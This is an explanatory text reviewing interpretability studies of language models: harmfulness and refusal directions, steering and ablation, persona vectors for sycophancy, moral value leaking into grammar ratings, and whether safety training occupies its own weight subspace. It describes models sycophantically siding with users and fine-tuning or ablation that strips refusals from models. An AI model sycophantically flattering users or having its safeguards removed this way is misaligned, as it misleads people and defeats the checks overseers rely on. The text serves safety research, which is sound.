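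So far this shows only that the two kinds of request produce different activations. To find out whether the network uses the difference, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see how its output changes. In steering, they add some amount of the arrow. Adding five units of d moves a harmless request from (1, 1) to (5, 4). In ablation, they remove whatever lies along the arrow:

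x′ = x − (d · x)d

Here x is the point and d · x is its score. The request at (3, 4) moves to (−0.84, 1.12), which has a score of 0. Its position at right angles to the arrow stays the same.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether chat models that comply with harmful requests recognise the harm. They recorded activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the end of the user's request and after the formatting markers that follow it, just before the model starts its reply.

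The most useful cases were the models' mistakes, when they accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of these requests, the activations were still grouped by whether the request was harmful. After the formatting markers, they were grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The models had therefore often represented a request as harmful even when they accepted it.

Steering harmless requests along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make the models refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%, though the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues call this low because requests that the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57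 with the refusal direction. It is still higher than chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

Their best experiment followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". This direction made models refuse in ordinary conversation, so it must affect their judgement of harm and not just push them towards saying no. Steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". That result is harder to interpret, because a push towards "No" could hide a change in the model's judgement.

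Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed. In Ryle's terms, the models' character changed.

The harmfulness direction also varied by type of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89. We would expect this if recognising harm takes knowledge of many different dangers and refusing is a single response to all of them.

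These results suggest that sensitivity and threshold, the two numbers used earlier to describe refusals, correspond at least partly to different things in the network. But the harmfulness direction, like sensitivity, depends on which examples the researchers labelled harmful. When they used the Qwen2 version to detect unsafe messages in a different collection, it caught only 34% of them. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether steering affected the models' general ability, and they warn that their findings may not hold for larger models.

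### Adjusting a character trait

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain description of a trait and computes the difference between the average activations for replies that show the trait and for replies that don't. Developers can use the resulting direction to monitor the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

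*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a direction has to be made for the trait it changes. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B philosophical questions along with the user's own opinion. Without steering, Gemma sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. The researchers compared a direction built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers with directions for playing a sceptic, a judge or a devil's advocate. The role directions came from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) and were not made to target sycophancy.

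On average, the role directions reduced the log-odds of the agreeing answer by 68% as much as the targeted direction did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. In Gemma, the sceptic direction lowered the rate of agreement by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the targeted direction. Random directions of the same strength also reduced Qwen's sycophancy, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the network in any way at all.

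The role directions were almost at right angles to the targeted one, with absolute similarities below 0.17. If several nearly unrelated changes all reduce sycophancy, we have no reason to think any one of them shows where the network stores it. Alcohol makes many people less shy, but that doesn't mean shyness has its own compartment in the brain. An adjustable direction shows that a trait responds to a certain change, but it doesn't show that the trait is a separate module.

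A direction's label also may not predict its effect. Directions for agreeable roles, such as a peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy. Adding a direction for playing a scientist reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to subtract it to get the same effect. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that some traits interfere with each other when researchers steer both at once, and suggests thinking of traits as places on a map instead of as a set of sliders.

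There is little evidence about how steering affects general ability. Kelkar and colleagues found that Qwen judged all 16 true or false factual claims correctly when steered towards the sceptic or the judge, but they did not test general ability more widely. When they steered it hard towards a pacifist, it got stuck repeating "the truth that is the truth". *PERSONA* (2026) tested a method that adjusts the amount of steering for each question, and found that scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA stayed the same or rose slightly in three model families. But the method barely steered on MMLU, so that result doesn't show how stronger steering would affect scores.

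Lu and colleagues used a similar method and report that it reduced harmful replies "without degrading capabilities". They compared the default assistant with 275 other roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found a direction in the activations that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character. They limited the activations along this direction to their normal range. Ordinary tasks such as coding tend to keep a model in character, so the limit should rarely affect them. This is a good way to correct a model's conduct, but it doesn't show that its character and abilities use different parts of the network.

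### When moral value affects grammar

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral goodness separate from good grammar. They wrote 68 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, each with anywhere from zero to several grammatical mistakes. Another 68 sentences described a good or bad act with a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist.

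People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Several models separated the two less well than people did. The table shows how closely each model's ratings followed the quality it was meant to judge and how closely they followed moral value.

| Model | Grammar ratings and actual grammar | Grammar ratings and moral value | Price ratings and actual price | Price ratings and moral value |
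|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about someone abandoning their children and 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about paying for clean water. The influence ran mostly from morality to grammar and price, since the models' moral ratings closely matched people's regardless of grammar or price. Cho and colleagues compared the models' price estimates with shop prices instead of human ratings, so their study doesn't show how much a terrible act would affect people's estimates of what a nearby watch is worth.

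Cho and colleagues then used a separate set of sentences to find a direction for moral value in the three models with public weights, and intervened on it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation with people's moral judgements on other scenarios fell from 0.92 to 0.68, so the model had been using the direction to make those judgements. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings also came closer to people's. The 0.55 is the best result among many layers, so it probably overstates the method's effect, and it comes from reversing the moral component, not just deleting it. Deleting it also improved the grammar ratings. These changes were larger than those in ratings of animals' sizes, but Cho and colleagues did not test general ability.

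The repair is a kind of separation, because removing the moral part improved the grammar ratings. This means that the network had separate information about grammar and that moral information was interfering with it. If the network had only one signal for all kinds of good, doing so would have ruined the grammar ratings along with the moral ones. Two properties can share a representation and still be distinct.

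It is also unclear how far the study's results apply to values in the sense used here. Like the amoralist landlord, a model can rate an act as wrong without avoiding such acts, so the study shows that the ability to judge morality interferes with other abilities, such as judging grammar. Cho and colleagues suggest that overlaps like this could help explain emergent misalignment, but have not tested this. The overlap also appeared in pretrained models, so post-training can't be its only source. The newer commercial models kept the ratings separate, which suggests that better models may learn to make the distinction.

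### Does safety training have its own place in the weights?

Some methods for keeping a model safe during fine-tuning assume that safety training changed the weights in only a few directions, which together define a subspace. A subspace is like a flat sheet of paper in a room, which extends in two dimensions out of three. If safety had a subspace to itself, developers could protect it by fine-tuning the weights only in other directions.

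Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion weights. They compared each model's weights before and after post-training to find the directions in which the weights changed most. They then trained the post-trained models further, on either maths problems or harmful replies, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. For comparison, they did the same with random directions.

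The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions. The harm score runs from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

| Model and measure | Before further training | After full further training | Top-ranked directions only | Random directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths accuracy | 47% | 61% | 55% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, harm score | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74–1.78 |
| Llama 2 7B, maths accuracy | 20% | 30% | 26% | 25% |
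| Llama 2 7B, harm score | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09–2.15 |

The top-ranked directions increased both the maths gains and the harm more than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions matter for learning in general and have no special connection with safety. When they trained models on a mixture of maths and harmful replies and removed the part along these directions, the maths gains and the harm shrank together.

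In Llama 2 7B, the top-ranked directions preserved more than random ones did, especially for harm. They preserved about 52% of the increase in harm, compared with 21% to 25% for random directions, and 60% of the gain in maths, compared with 50%. The top-ranked directions may therefore have had some special connection with safety in that model, though not nearly enough to isolate safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the directions in which different kinds of training changed the weights. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training and safety training should have changed the same directions, with the harmful training undoing the safety training. But harmful training overlapped more with maths training than with post-training. This may be partly because the researchers ran the harmful and maths training in the same way, starting from the same model.

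Finally, they compared activations and found that harmful prompts and maths prompts varied along largely the same main directions. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' findings, because a harmfulness direction can separate two sets of requests even if it accounts for little of the variation within either. Similarly, if two crowds are spread over the whole length and width of a hall and one stands on a low platform, people's positions vary mainly along the same directions in both crowds, but their height separates the crowds perfectly.

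Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control a fixed model, but they argue that this doesn't show that any lasting region holds only safety. They tested only linear directions, so safety could still occupy a region with a more complicated shape.

They also tested general knowledge with MMLU in two of the Qwen models. For the models trained on the mixture, the scores stayed at about 61% to 62% and 64% to 65% no matter how much of the change they removed, while the harm scores moved. In these experiments, safety was hard to separate from a skill the models were learning at the same time, but it could change without affecting their existing general knowledge.
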